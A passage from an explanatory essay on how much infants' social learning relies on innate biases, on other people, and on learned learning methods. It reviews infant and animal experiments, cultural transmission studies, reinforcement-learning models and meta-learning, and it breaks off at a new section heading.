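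A built-in concept of agents would leave a learner with much less to learn. If a hand can start in any of 20 places and a cup can stand in any of 20 others, there are 400 possible reaches to learn about. A baby who assumes that the person wants the cup can predict all 400 from that assumption alone.

Within their first year, infants seem to assume that a person who keeps reaching for a toy wants that toy. In a 1998 experiment by Amanda Woodward, babies watched a hand repeatedly reach for one of two toys until they lost interest. Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. Nine-month-olds looked longer when the hand reached to the same place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy, as if they had expected the person to want the same toy. The effect was weaker in five-month-olds. Researchers generally take longer looking to mean that the baby is surprised,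 although other things can hold a baby's attention too.

Three-month-olds provide a harder test because they can't yet reach for and pick up things themselves. Jessica Sommerville, Woodward and Amy Needham reported in 2005 that babies of this age treated another person's reach as aimed at a toy after a few minutes of wearing sticky mittens that let them pick up toys, but not before this practice. That looks like very fast learning. But Shari Liu, Neon Brooks and Spelke reported in 2019, from five experiments with 152 three-month-olds, that babies without any such practice looked longer at a needlessly roundabout reach if the hand changed an object on contact. The effect disappeared when there was a short gap between the touch and the change, or when the hand simply grasped the object without changing it.

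These results suggest that babies start with, or very quickly acquire, some expectation about causes and efficient action, and that they extend it to ordinary reaching through their own practice. The results can't show that the expectation is unlearned, because a three-month-old has already watched people do things for hundreds of hours.

### Faces

In 1975, Carolyn Goren and colleagues showed 40 newborns, about nine minutes old on average, a moving paddle with a drawing on it. The babies turned their eyes and heads further to follow a simple face than to follow the same features scrambled or a blank outline. Mark Johnson, John Morton and colleagues found a similar preference in 1991 in babies less than an hour old, although in one experiment it appeared in eye movements but not clearly in head turns. The babies in the 1975 study probably didn't learn what a face looks like in nine minutes,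 particularly if the delivery room staff were wearing masks.

Johnson and Morton explained the preference with two mechanisms. The first, Conspec, is innate and probably depends on structures below the cortex. It contains only a crude pattern, roughly two dark patches above a third, and turns the baby's eyes towards anything that matches. The second, Conlern, depends on the cortex and learns about the faces the baby then sees. Babies' tendency to follow face-like patterns fades between four and six weeks of age, and they later prefer faces in other tests. Johnson and Morton took this as a sign that Conlern was taking over from Conspec.

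Newborns' innate preference for faces may be cruder than earlier researchers thought. Viola Macchi Cassia, Chiara Turati and Francesca Simion reported in 2004 that newborns preferred patterns with more in the top half than the bottom, and did not prefer a proper face to a scrambled one that was equally top-heavy. But Teresa Farroni and colleagues found in 2005 that the preference for upright faces disappeared when they reversed light and dark, which a bias towards top-heavy patterns alone wouldn't predict. Real eyes are darker than the skin around them, so sensitivity to that contrast would help a baby find them.

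Babies have a similar bias toward certain sounds. Schuwerk and Rakoczy describe a 1990 experiment in which newborns preferred the exaggerated speech that adults use with infants to ordinary adult speech. They also cite a replication with more than 2,500 babies aged 3 to 15 months, which found an average effect of about 0.35 standard deviations. That effect is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance. The newborn finding is weaker evidence of an innate bias than the finding about faces, because babies hear muffled speech before birth but don't see faces.

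With an inborn bias toward faces like Conspec, a baby spends less time looking at the wrong data. The genes need to specify only a few patches of light and dark. If the baby looks at his mother's face twice as often as he would by chance, he can learn about faces twice as fast, using the same general method he uses to learn about spoons. He still has to learn what a frown means and whom to trust.

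### Helpers and hinderers

Being born with a way to evaluate people would help the baby much more. Suppose he sees one villager help an old man with a heavy basket and another knock it out of the man's hands. If the baby were born preferring people who help, he could start judging the villagers without first being mistreated by them.

In 2007, Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported evidence that babies prefer characters who help others to characters who hinder them. Babies watched a wooden shape with eyes try to climb a hill and fail. One character then pushed it up, and another pushed it down. When the babies could reach for either character, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds chose the helper. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the climber with an object that had no eyes and didn't move by itself, and babies showed no preference between the two characters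 that pushed it.

Other laboratories had mixed results. In 2012, Damian Scarf and colleagues pointed out that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it up, and found that babies chose whichever character they had seen paired with the bouncing. In 2018, Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the published studies of infants' preferences for helpful characters and estimated that about two in three infants chose the helper, compared with 26 of 28 in the first experiment.

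ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that repeat important infant experiments together, then ran a much larger test, with Hamlin among the researchers. In *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, 37 laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and could use the results of 567. Of the infants who saw a climber, 49.3% chose the helper. Of those who saw an inanimate object, 55.8% chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from 50%, or from the other. *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) restates one result, about whether infants had watched the scene until they lost interest, and leaves the conclusions unchanged.

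About 300 infants saw the climber, so the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. If two in three infants preferred the helper in this version of the test, the researchers would almost certainly have noticed. However, the study excluded 44% of the infants it tested, and a preference might still appear at a later age or with a different story. In brain recordings from infants who saw a character helped or hindered with a box, a signal that researchers associate with social perception was stronger for the hinderer, but the recordings didn't show that the infants wanted to approach the helper or avoid the hinderer. Noticing the difference between helping and hindering is useful, but a learner still has to learn which to prefer.

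Evidence from older children is more encouraging. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) tested 118 toddlers of about 15 months. A character wanted one of two toys, and someone swapped the toys between their boxes while the character was away. Two other agents then each opened a box. If both agents had seen the swap, the toddlers preferred the one that opened the box with the wanted toy. If neither had seen it, they preferred the one that opened the box where the wanted toy used to be.

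In this experiment, toddlers apparently judged agents by their intentions. That would be a sophisticated evaluation, but 15-month-olds have had time to learn a good deal about being helped. The finding also needs a large replication like the one the hill experiment has had, especially since it depends on toddlers tracking someone's false belief.

### False beliefs

For a long time, psychologists thought children couldn't recognize that someone else had a false belief until about age four, when most can say where a person will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon challenged that view in 2005 with a nonverbal experiment. They showed 56 infants aged 15 months a woman hiding a toy slice of watermelon in one of two boxes. When the toy moved to the other box without her seeing it, the infants looked longer if she then reached into the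 box that now held it than if she reached into the one where she had left it. The infants seemed surprised that she knew where the toy was without having seen it move.

Victoria Southgate and colleagues reported in 2007 that, before a person acted, 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked first towards the place where the person would wrongly expect an object to be.

Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) note a simpler interpretation of many such results, in which a child tracks only whether somebody knows where an object is. The table gives the looking behavior expected of children using different methods after a toy has moved from the left box to the right.

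| What the child keeps track of | The woman saw the move | The woman didn't see the move |
|---|---|---|
| Her beliefs | Right | Left |
| Only whether she knows | Right | No clear preference |
| Only where the toy is | Right | Right |

A child who tracks the woman's belief looks left when she missed the move. A child who looks right when she saw the move and everywhere when she missed it has distinguished the two cases without working out what she believes. But a child might also look left by following a rule such as "people search where they last saw the thing". In ordinary life this rule would be nearly as useful to a learner as a concept of belief, though it would fail when somebody lied about where the thing was.

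An even simpler possibility is that what other people see influences young infants' own memories. In one experiment, changes in pupil size suggested that nine-month-olds expected an object to be where an agent wrongly believed it was, while eighteen-month-olds seemed to remember where it really was. The younger infants could therefore react as if they understood a false belief when they had only made the same mistake as the agent. This bias might still help babies learn from people who know more than they do.

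Many attempts to repeat the early experiments failed. Lucie Zimmer, whose doctoral thesis includes a manuscript from the ManyBabies project on false beliefs, reports that failures outnumbered successes among tests of where children look before a person acts. In several of these tests, children didn't reliably predict what a person would do even when the person had no false belief. Baillargeon and colleagues have argued that changes to the procedure explain some of the failures. In reply, *Do infants understand false beliefs?* maintains that it is an open question whether infants fully understand other minds, and calls for a joint investigation.

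ManyBabies 2, which included researchers from both sides, began with knowledge and ignorance because these are simpler than belief. In the team's cartoon, a small animal runs through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y and hides in a box at one of its two exits. A second animal chases it. While the chaser is out of sight in the tunnel, an eye-tracker records which exit the viewer is watching. In the first pilot, 65 toddlers spent 70.7% of this time looking at the correct exit, and 42 adults spent 75.3%, so both groups could follow the chaser's goal.

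*Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 703 adults and 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months. In the main test, an animal hidden in one box moved to the other while a chaser either watched or was away. Adults looked towards the hidden animal's exit when the chaser knew where it was, but showed no such preference when the chaser didn't know. Toddlers looked towards that exit in both cases. According to Zimmer, they did so even more when the chaser didn't know, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

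This is the project's latest available result, and in February 2026 a university repository still listed it as a preprint that had not been peer reviewed. Toddlers may still be able to distinguish knowledge from ignorance, and the team warned beforehand that a negative result would be hard to interpret. They had designed the story to suit later tests of false belief, so it had more steps than a test of knowledge needs, and toddlers may have lost track of it. But the experiment had far more participants than the early studies and showed no sign of the expected effect, so a learner probably can't rely on understanding beliefs from the start.

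A different experiment by Zimmer and colleagues used language. Toddlers heard that one character "knows" a toy is in his box and another "thinks" it is in his own. The 199 children tested at 27 months tended to look first at the box of the character who knew, as did the 131 tested at 36 months. Their preference switched after a question about where the toy was, which complicates the result. By 27 months, children have also heard two years of talk about what people know and think.

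### Animals raised under control

Researchers can't raise a human baby without faces to see how he responds to his first one, but they can do this with chicks. A chick hatched in darkness sees nothing until researchers show it something, and it can walk and choose between things soon after hatching.

Giorgio Vallortigara, Lucia Regolin and Fabio Marconato used this method in 2005. They showed chicks dots that followed the joints of a walking hen, and other dots that moved randomly or as one rigid object. The chicks went towards the walking hen. They were equally drawn to a walking cat, so they recognised how animals move in general rather than how hens move. Later experiments by Vallortigara's group found that inexperienced chicks also prefer face-like patterns and things that start moving or change speed by themselves. Human newborns appear to share at least one of these preferences. Simion,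 Regolin and Hermann Bulf reported in 2008 that two-day-old babies looked longer at dots that moved like a walking hen than at dots that moved randomly.

The chicks are the best evidence that some social preferences are unlearned, because they had no visual experience. An embryo in an egg can hear sounds and feel itself move, but neither would teach it how a cat walks.

These preferences are also separate from learning in the brain. In the 1980s, Johnson, Gabriel Horn and colleagues found that damage to one part of a chick's forebrain stopped it from learning to prefer a particular object but left its preference for a stuffed hen intact. This work helped lead Johnson to distinguish Conspec from Conlern. A chick that imprints on the first conspicuous thing it follows could easily become attached to a swaying branch, but a crude liking for heads and animal movement makes it much more likely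 to choose its mother.

Other abilities of newly hatched chicks do depend on experience, including one that looks like innate knowledge of objects. Justin Wood raises chicks in chambers where the only objects they see are virtual ones on screens. In 2013, he reported that chicks that had seen a single object from a narrow range of angles could later recognise it from new angles. Wood and Samantha Wood later found that chicks raised with objects that changed abruptly, instead of turning smoothly, didn't learn to recognise them in this flexible way.

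In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood asked whether a general learner could learn to recognise the object from the same experience. They built a virtual copy of the chamber and recorded what a chick moving around it would see. They trained transformers, a general type of neural network, on these images without telling them what the images contained. The networks learned to produce similar descriptions of images that came close together in time. This helps because images a moment apart usually show the same object from slightly different angles. Like the chicks, the networks could recognise the object from new angles.

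The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers had to train an extra classifier to read the networks' answers, while the chicks showed theirs by walking to a screen. But it still seriously weakens the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this ability, because the chicks' few days of experience contained enough information to learn it. The same test can't explain the preferences of chicks that had seen nothing, because a learner can't learn from images it never received, whatever its method.

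Studies of monkeys raised without seeing faces conflict. Yoichi Sugita raised ten infant monkeys this way for 6 to 24 months, and reported in 2008 that they still preferred pictures of faces to pictures of objects. After a month of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, they became better at telling apart faces of the kind they had seen. But in 2017, Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that three monkeys raised without faces didn't look at faces more than at other things. These monkeys also lacked the face-selective areas that normally develop in the cortex, though they had areas that responded to hands, which they had seen often. Both studies were small and neither tested the monkeys at birth, so the monkeys in the 2017 study could have had an early bias that faded because they saw no faces. That study is good evidence that the face-selective areas need experience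 to develop.

### Attachment through bodily care

An interest in faces doesn't by itself make a baby want company. Shir Atzil, Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues proposed in 2018 that babies learn to want company through having their bodily needs met. A newborn can't feed himself, stay warm or calm down easily without help. The researchers call the body's way of anticipating its needs and preparing to meet them *allostasis*, and they define a social animal as one that depends on others for it. Each time the mother feeds, warms or soothes her baby, he feels better. He comes to associate her face, voice and smell with relief, and eventually her presence is rewarding in itself.

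Feedback of this sort is prompt and frequent. Suppose a baby feeds eight times a day and each feed brings relief with a value of 1. The value he gives his mother's face starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 at each feed. It reaches 0.57 after one day and more than 0.99 after a week. A bias towards looking at faces would make this easier, since a baby who looked at the ceiling while feeding might learn to value the ceiling instead.

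If the proposal is right, social motivation can develop from a bodily reward that every animal needs anyway, without a separate reward for company. The infant would still need several bodily signals, such as hunger and cold, unless the brain combines them into one measure of how well the body is doing. Atzil and colleagues go further and deny that infants have any core social knowledge. They think infants build their concepts of people from regularities in what they sense.

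Part of their evidence comes from brain scans. The large networks in the cortex that adults use in social thinking also help to regulate the body, and newborns don't yet have them in their adult form. Activity in important parts of one network isn't synchronized until about six months of age. This fits the idea that adult social skill takes a long time to build. But it is little evidence for or against drives in the brainstem or a crude face detector below the cortex, because neither needs those networks.

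They also point to rats. Some mother rats lick and care for their pups more than others do, and their daughters tend to become similar mothers. When researchers give the pups of inattentive mothers to attentive ones, the adopted daughters grow up attentive. Upbringing evidently has a strong effect on how a rat treats her own young. But the experiment doesn't show that a rat raised with average care has to learn that company brings milk and warmth before she takes any interest in it.

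Some evidence fits poorly with Atzil and colleagues' proposal that infants learn attachment from bodily care. In Wood's experiments, chicks follow images on a screen that never feed or warm them. This shows that evolution can produce attachment that isn't learned from bodily care, although a species that depends entirely on its parents might work differently, since chicks can feed themselves almost from hatching. Infant monkeys also grew attached to a cloth figure instead of their source of milk, but Atzil and colleagues can reply that soft contact calms the body too. That reply is reasonable, but if every pleasant effect of a companion counts as bodily regulation, the proposal becomes difficult to test.

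Young rats' behavior is harder to explain this way. Regina Sullivan and colleagues reported in 2000 that for about the first nine days of life, rat pups learn to approach a smell even when it comes with a mild electric shock, while older pups learn to avoid it. A learner that simply valued whatever made its body feel better would avoid the smell at any age. Young pups seem to learn in a special way while they can't survive without their mother, however roughly she treats them.

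## How much of the learning is done for the child by other people?

A baby who stays close to his mother can get information from her as well as milk and warmth. A mother who is new to a fishing village knows, by the time her baby can walk, which dogs bite and what happens to people who don't repay a loan. If he can learn these things from her, he doesn't have to provoke a dog or default on a loan to find out. A person may therefore be able to learn a strategy that takes more trials than fit into one lifetime, because other people have already done most of them.

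### Sharing a search between lives

In *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) tested whether people can share a search in this way. They put 80 adults into ten chains of eight and had them play ten video games in which coloured blocks obeyed unknown rules. Each player had two lives per game and then left a message for the next player, who could keep, edit or delete it.

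The first players completed almost 20 levels across the ten games. Each later generation completed about 1.5 more than the one before on average, so the eighth completed roughly ten more than the first. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. Players who did badly often still passed on the message, so the next player could recover.

Other people played alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain and the average lone player reached the same level after roughly the same number of lives. The messages therefore didn't shorten the search much, but they let eight people share it, with two lives each.

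The same could apply to human lifetimes. A million games, fewer than the Hanabi agents needed to adapt to new partners, would take about 14 lifetimes. Fourteen generations could build up that much experience if they lost none of it. Suppose instead that each generation adds one lifetime of experience and loses a fraction f of what it inherited. The total stops growing at

1/f lifetimes

because each generation then loses as much as it adds. A village that loses half can never hold more than two lifetimes of experience, and one that loses a tenth can hold ten. To hold 14, it must lose no more than about 7%. Experience doesn't really add up this neatly, but the sum shows why small losses in copying matter so much.

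The rules of the video games also stayed the same from one generation to the next, but some social knowledge goes out of date. For example, a warning about the harbourmaster is no longer useful once he retires. Customs about repaying favours last longer, and a newcomer would find them hardest to work out alone.

### What different kinds of help save

Copying saves a learner from searching for the right sequence of actions, as in the combination lock. But someone who only copies doesn't know which steps matter. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes experiments in which infants copied an adult who tapped a box before opening it, although the tapping didn't help to open it.

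A teacher can show which steps matter and start with the easy ones. According to *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello and his colleagues count something as teaching only if one individual intends another to learn from it.

People can use language to tell a learner about things she has not seen. A villager can describe a betrayal from ten years ago, or explain a motive that nobody can observe. A neighbour can warn her in one sentence about a danger too rare for her to have met.

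Approval and disapproval help a child learn faster and more safely. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* gives the example of a farmer's child planting corn. If the crop fails months later, the child can't tell whether the cause was the planting, the soil or the weather. An adult who objects to badly spaced kernels gives feedback at once. Being scolded for picking a poisonous mushroom also does less harm than eating it. This feedback works like the signal after each correct step on the lock, and somebody in a village usually knows the steps already.

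### Combining advice with experience

Advice can be vague or wrong, so a learner has to weigh it against what she sees. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a computer model that does this in video games like those in the chains. It treats each possible set of rules as a small program, with lines such as "yellow kills the player". After experience E and a message L, its confidence in a set of rules T is proportional to

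P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

P(E | T) is the chance that the rules would have produced the events the model has observed, which it estimates by running the program. A language model estimates P(L | T), the chance that a player who believed these rules would have written the message. P(T) is higher for sets with fewer rules. Games with only five objects allow more than 10²⁰ sets of rules, so the model keeps 20 candidate sets and revises them one rule at a time.

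The newcomer could reason in the same way about the unflattering story she heard. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the harbourmaster cheats people. If her neighbour would tell such a story 80% of the time about a cheat and 10% of the time about an honest man, hearing it should raise her estimate to 47%. But if the neighbour hates the harbourmaster and would tell the story 80% of the time in either case, her estimate should stay at 10%. The model can't distinguish these two situations. In their slides, Colas and colleagues say they assume the adviser is knowledgeable.

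The study compared the model with 120 people. With advice from an earlier human player, the median number of lives that people needed fell from 4 to 2.25, and the model's fell from 2.5 to 1.25. In four of the games, players who had read a warning died 37% to 67% less often. A standard reinforcement learning agent, which learned by trial and error alone, didn't complete any level within ten lives. Advice helped people least in games that needed quick reactions. Some social skills are probably similar, since being told that jokes need good timing isn't enough to make someone funny.

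Colas and colleagues also ran chains of ten model players, each with two lives. Performance rose over the generations in eight of the ten games, and the first player had already mastered the other two. In two games, later players sometimes did worse than earlier ones. One of these games had two workable strategies, but a message could describe only one, so later players tended not to look for the other.

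Wrong advice did more direct harm. About 11% of the human messages contained errors. One person and one model player who read a false warning about green blocks did not touch them in the first three attempts, while other players touched them five times on average. A false rumour could keep the newcomer away from a useful friend for much longer, because she would never see the evidence against it.

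These chains are good evidence that knowledge can accumulate across very short lives. But the model started with the information that games contain objects, collisions, and ways to win and lose, and its language model was trained on human text. The experiment doesn't explain how a child comes to understand advice.

### Copying without reading minds

A child can copy people before he can follow advice. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) simulated how much a learner gains from copying without considering what the other person wants or believes. Their learner moved around a board of 100 squares, with walls and four special squares worth 0, 25, 50 and 75 points. It played ten rounds in which it could watch an expert, then ten more alone. Each round lasted at most 40 moves, so the learner made no more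 than 400 moves with the expert present.

Some learners tended to move towards the expert. Others added a fixed bonus to the value of any move they saw the expert make. If the newcomer used the second method and saw an old fisherman turn left at the rocks, she would value turning left there more highly.

While the expert was present, both kinds of copier scored higher than any solitary learner, and those that used the bonus matched the expert. Once the expert was gone, copiers that had also built an internal map of the board kept improving and overtook the other copiers, while those without a map did worse than solitary learners. The copiers' maps were more like the expert's than a solitary learner's map was, because the copiers had followed the expert through the places that mattered. When the researchers swapped two of the rewards, all the learners with maps adapted.

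So a learner can pick up much of what an expert knows without thinking about the expert's mind. Keßler and colleagues didn't include any learners that inferred what the expert wanted, so the study can't show how much that ability would add. They also haven't yet tested the predictions on people. Their expert wanted the same squares as the learner and had no reason to hide them.

### Keeping standards after the praise stops

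A parent's approval is useful feedback, but it stops when the parent isn't there. *Value Internalization* (Rong and Kleiman-Weiner, 2024) shows that this is a serious problem for an ordinary learner. An agent moved around a small grid and lost 0.045 points for each step forward. A caregiver gave it 0.4 points whenever it reached a green square. A four-step trip to the square therefore earned 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 points with the caregiver present and lost 0.18 points without. After 6,000 rounds the caregiver left, and the agent soon stopped going to the square.

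The researchers then gave the agent a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's rewards. The agent's total reward was

environmental reward + P × caregiver's reward + (1 − P) × predicted reward

where P is 1 when the caregiver is present and 0 otherwise. This agent kept going to the green square just as often after the caregiver left. It could also go on learning. After training with one obstacle, it practised alone with five, and did about as well as an agent that still had the caregiver.

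The same method worked for helping. In another version, the caregiver rewarded the agent when a different player reached the square, which required the agent to carry a boulder out of that player's way. With the second network, the agent kept helping after the caregiver left. A child who has learned to share this way might share with other children when no adult is watching.

The training has to be thorough. When the second network had only a twelfth of the usual data, the agent collected predicted reward by going in loops and reached the square less often. A child might similarly learn to say "sorry" constantly without changing what he does. But a child could get the amount of feedback needed, since 6,000 rounds at ten a day would take less than two years.

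This model also complicates the earlier suggestion that learned rewards fade when nothing good follows them. The second network learns only while the caregiver is present, so later experience can't weaken what it has learned. If people learn values like this, a standard from childhood could last as long as an inborn one, and an observer would have trouble telling the two apart.

However, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner assume a socially motivated learner that cares about the caregiver's reward from the start. They explain how the learner can keep its values after the praise stops, but not why it cares about praise.

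### Children and apes

If learning from others helps so much, other animals with capable brains might be expected to do more of it. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre, and had grown up in close contact with people. Testing took three to five hours per participant, spread over several days. These are the average proportions of correct answers:

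| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes and tools | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Following gaze and reading intentions | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on the physical tasks, and were much worse at using a stick to reach a reward (23% against 74%). They did far better on the social tasks (an average of 74% against 36%). Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture, and that a larger general intelligence doesn't explain the difference.

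About two thirds of that social gap comes from one narrow ability, learning from a demonstration, which was tested in only three trials. In one of them, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The children followed the example, while the apes tried to bite the tube or break it open. Without these trials, the gap would still be substantial, with the children averaging about 69% on the social score and the chimpanzees about 49%.

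In the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*, the primatologist Frans de Waal noted that humans tested both groups, so the apes had to learn from another species while the children did not. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies with these tasks, it made no significant difference whether apes dealt with people or other apes. They also found that the children were shyer than the apes, which should have put the children at a disadvantage.

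The children had also been talking for about a year and had spent two and a half years with adults who showed them things. The study establishes that children have unusual social skills by that age, but it can't show which of those skills they inherited and which they learned.

### Are children born ready to be taught?

The psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely think that children are innately ready to be taught, a theory they call natural pedagogy. As *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* explains, they start from the fact that a learner often can't see why people do what they do. For example, a child who watches his mother rinse a net in fresh water can't tell whether the rinsing matters or is just her habit. They argue that once human customs had become this hard to interpret, evolution favoured adults who signalled what was worth learning and children who recognised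 the signals.

Mattos and Hinzen (2015), in *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy*, list three parts of this readiness. Infants notice signals that somebody is addressing them, such as eye contact. They then expect the person to refer to something. They also assume that what they learn applies to a whole kind of thing, not just the object in front of them. With this last assumption, they would need much less experience. If a mother points to one jellyfish and looks alarmed, her baby can become wary of all jellyfish.

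*Social cognition* describes supporting evidence from infants who watched an adult turn on a light by touching a box with her head. They quickly learned to do the same if she had made eye contact first, but hardly any did if she hadn't. *The development of social learning* also cites several studies in which eye contact made infants more likely to follow someone's gaze.

Eye contact might have this effect only because it is interesting. In *Is ostension any more than attention?*, Szufnarowska, Rohlfing and colleagues (2014) found that six-month-olds also followed an adult's gaze to an object when she had shivered while looking down, without making eye contact, but not when she had only looked down. The researchers conclude that a central part of natural pedagogy is false. Their conclusion is fair for the claim that infants follow gaze only after somebody addresses them, but the experiment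 didn't test whether infants generalise more from things that people deliberately show them.

Cecilia Heyes, another psychologist, thinks that children inherit much less. In her view, imitation and mind-reading are "cognitive gadgets", skills that people learn from one another much as they learn to read. According to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, she holds that only small changes to an ape-like mind were needed to start this process. In this view, a child inherits a tolerance and desire for company, some rough biases in attention, and general learning methods such as association.

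Imitation looks like a hard case for Heyes, because a baby can't see his own face and so can't easily match it to someone else's. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* outlines her proposal that the baby learns to link the sight of each movement with the feeling of making it. If his mother copies him many times when he raises his eyebrows, seeing raised eyebrows can prompt him to raise his own. He can then copy a new sequence by stringing together movements he can already match.

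If she is right, newborns shouldn't imitate, and upbringing should affect how well an animal imitates. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies a few weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. But in 2016, Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues reported no reliable copying of any gesture in 106 babies they followed through their first nine weeks. In 1993, Tomasello and colleagues found that three apes raised among people copied actions about as well as young children, while three raised by their mothers did much worse. Each group had only three apes, but the result suggests that Herrmann's apes might have done better on the tube if they had been raised differently.

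Both pieces of evidence support Heyes on imitation. Her position on natural pedagogy is less secure, because an infant could learn to imitate and still have an innate bias towards people who address him.

### Beliefs and conversation

Heyes and the psychologist Chris Frith argued in 2014 that children also learn from other people how to think about minds. Deaf children provide a way to test this. Most have hearing parents, and many have nobody to converse with fluently in their early years, although they see as much of other people's behaviour as other children do.

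In 2007, Brenda Schick and colleagues tested 176 deaf children between about four and eight years old. Those with deaf parents understood false beliefs as well as hearing children of the same age, but those with hearing parents were behind, whether they used sign language or speech, so deafness itself can't be the cause. The delay also appeared in tests that required very little language, so the children weren't just misunderstanding the questions.

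Until the late 1970s, most deaf people in Nicaragua had no shared sign language. When new schools in the capital brought deaf children together, the pupils began to create one. The first pupils grew up with an early, limited form of Nicaraguan Sign Language, and younger pupils learned it from them and made it richer. In 2009, Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas reported that the first group, by then adults, had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. These adults generally failed a false-belief test based on pictures, while younger signers usually passed. Over the next two years, some of the adults learned more of these signs, and their understanding of false beliefs improved.

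These adults had dealt with other people for over twenty years, at least the full lifetime budget, but still hadn't learned to pass a test that most hearing children pass by age five. This is strong evidence that trial and error isn't enough, and that this understanding doesn't simply mature with age. Some of the adults improved later, so a lack of early language didn't permanently prevent them from learning.

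The study was small, and the adults may have understood other people better in daily life than in the test. It also doesn't rule out some innate knowledge of minds, since language might build on what infants already know, as Spelke thinks. But if conversation improves people's understanding of minds, part of what looks like a natural talent comes from ideas that earlier speakers worked out and put into words.

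### Whom to trust, and why care?

Cultural learning works only if the child attends to the right people, trusts them and cares what they think. Newborns' bias towards faces and voices helps direct their attention. The agents that learned from experts on a grid needed similar help, and each expert's colour showed them how successful that expert was.

Children can partly learn whom to trust. In 2004, Melissa Koenig, Fabrice Clément and Paul Harris had three- and four-year-olds listen to one person who named familiar objects correctly and another who named them wrongly. The children preferred to learn new names from the accurate one. A child needs very little evidence to judge reliability this way. Suppose a reliable person names objects correctly 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50% of the time. Four correct names in a row multiply the odds that the speaker is reliable by 13. But the child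 has to know some of the names already, and the method fails against somebody who names objects correctly but lies about people. *Reasoning from social information enables efficient human intelligence* suggests that people's reliance on one another makes fast learning possible and also leaves them open to exploitation.

A child is fairly safe learning from his parents first, because they usually benefit when he does well. A farmer has no reason to teach his son to plant badly. But as Tooby and Cosmides pointed out, parents' interests aren't quite the same as their child's. A child who trusts his parents completely will learn which mushrooms are poisonous, but he may also learn to put his family's interests before his own.

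Caring what people think is harder to explain. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* proposes that children learn it, much as they might learn attachment through bodily care. Happy parents tend to bring comfort and angry ones tend to be loud and unpleasant, so a baby may come to value his parents' approval, eventually for its own sake. He would then need no primary reward for approval.

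The proposal is plausible for parents, whose moods affect a baby many times a day. It is less clear why the baby would later care about the opinion of a stranger who has never fed him, unless he generalises from his parents to everyone else. Heyes attributes more to culture than most psychologists do, but even she thinks children inherit a wish for company.

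## Can the foundations for fast learning themselves be learned?

If Heyes is right about cognitive gadgets, children learn some of their ways of learning from other people, as well as facts. With the right ideas in place, a general learner could work out whom to trust from a few dozen or a few hundred examples instead of millions. If it could also learn those ideas, nobody would have to build them in. But learning them takes experience too, either in the learner's own lifetime or before it.

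### Learning how to learn

Meta-learning is slow learning over many tasks that produces a system able to learn new tasks fast. Suppose the newcomer sells fish in one village after another, making ten sales in each. Every village has two buyers. One pays fairly nine times in ten and the other only one time in ten, but she can't tell by looking which is which. Researchers call this kind of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

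In her first few villages, she may use most of her ten sales finding the fair buyer. After many villages, she will have noticed that there is always one fair buyer and one cheat, so she can treat a bad sale to one as evidence that the other is fair. If she always sells to whichever buyer the results so far favour, she will choose the fair one for about 9.2 of her ten sales on average, compared with 5 if she chose at random.

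An artificial network can acquire this skill from reward alone. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the standard method. The network has weights, which only training changes, and an internal state, which changes from moment to moment like a working memory. In the fish market, training would go like this:

1. Pick a village at random and clear the network's internal state.
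2. At each sale, give the network its last choice and the payment it received. It updates its state and chooses a buyer.
3. After the ten sales, use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to adjust the weights slightly, so that choices leading to more total reward become more likely.
4. Repeat with another village, many times over.

The researchers then freeze the weights. The network can still find the fair buyer in a new village because its internal state records the results. If the slow training succeeds completely, the resulting fast learner behaves almost as well as possible in the kinds of village it trained on.

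Jane Wang, Matthew Botvinick and colleagues at DeepMind tested this in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016). Their trained networks did well on new bandit problems of the same kind and, to some extent, on related ones. According to *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020), such networks did almost as well as the best human-designed algorithms on simple tasks, but improving their performance on complex tasks remained a problem for future research.

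The network acquires a prior, which can mislead it. In a village where both buyers cheat, the newcomer would keep switching between them when she should take her fish elsewhere.

### Evolution as the slow process

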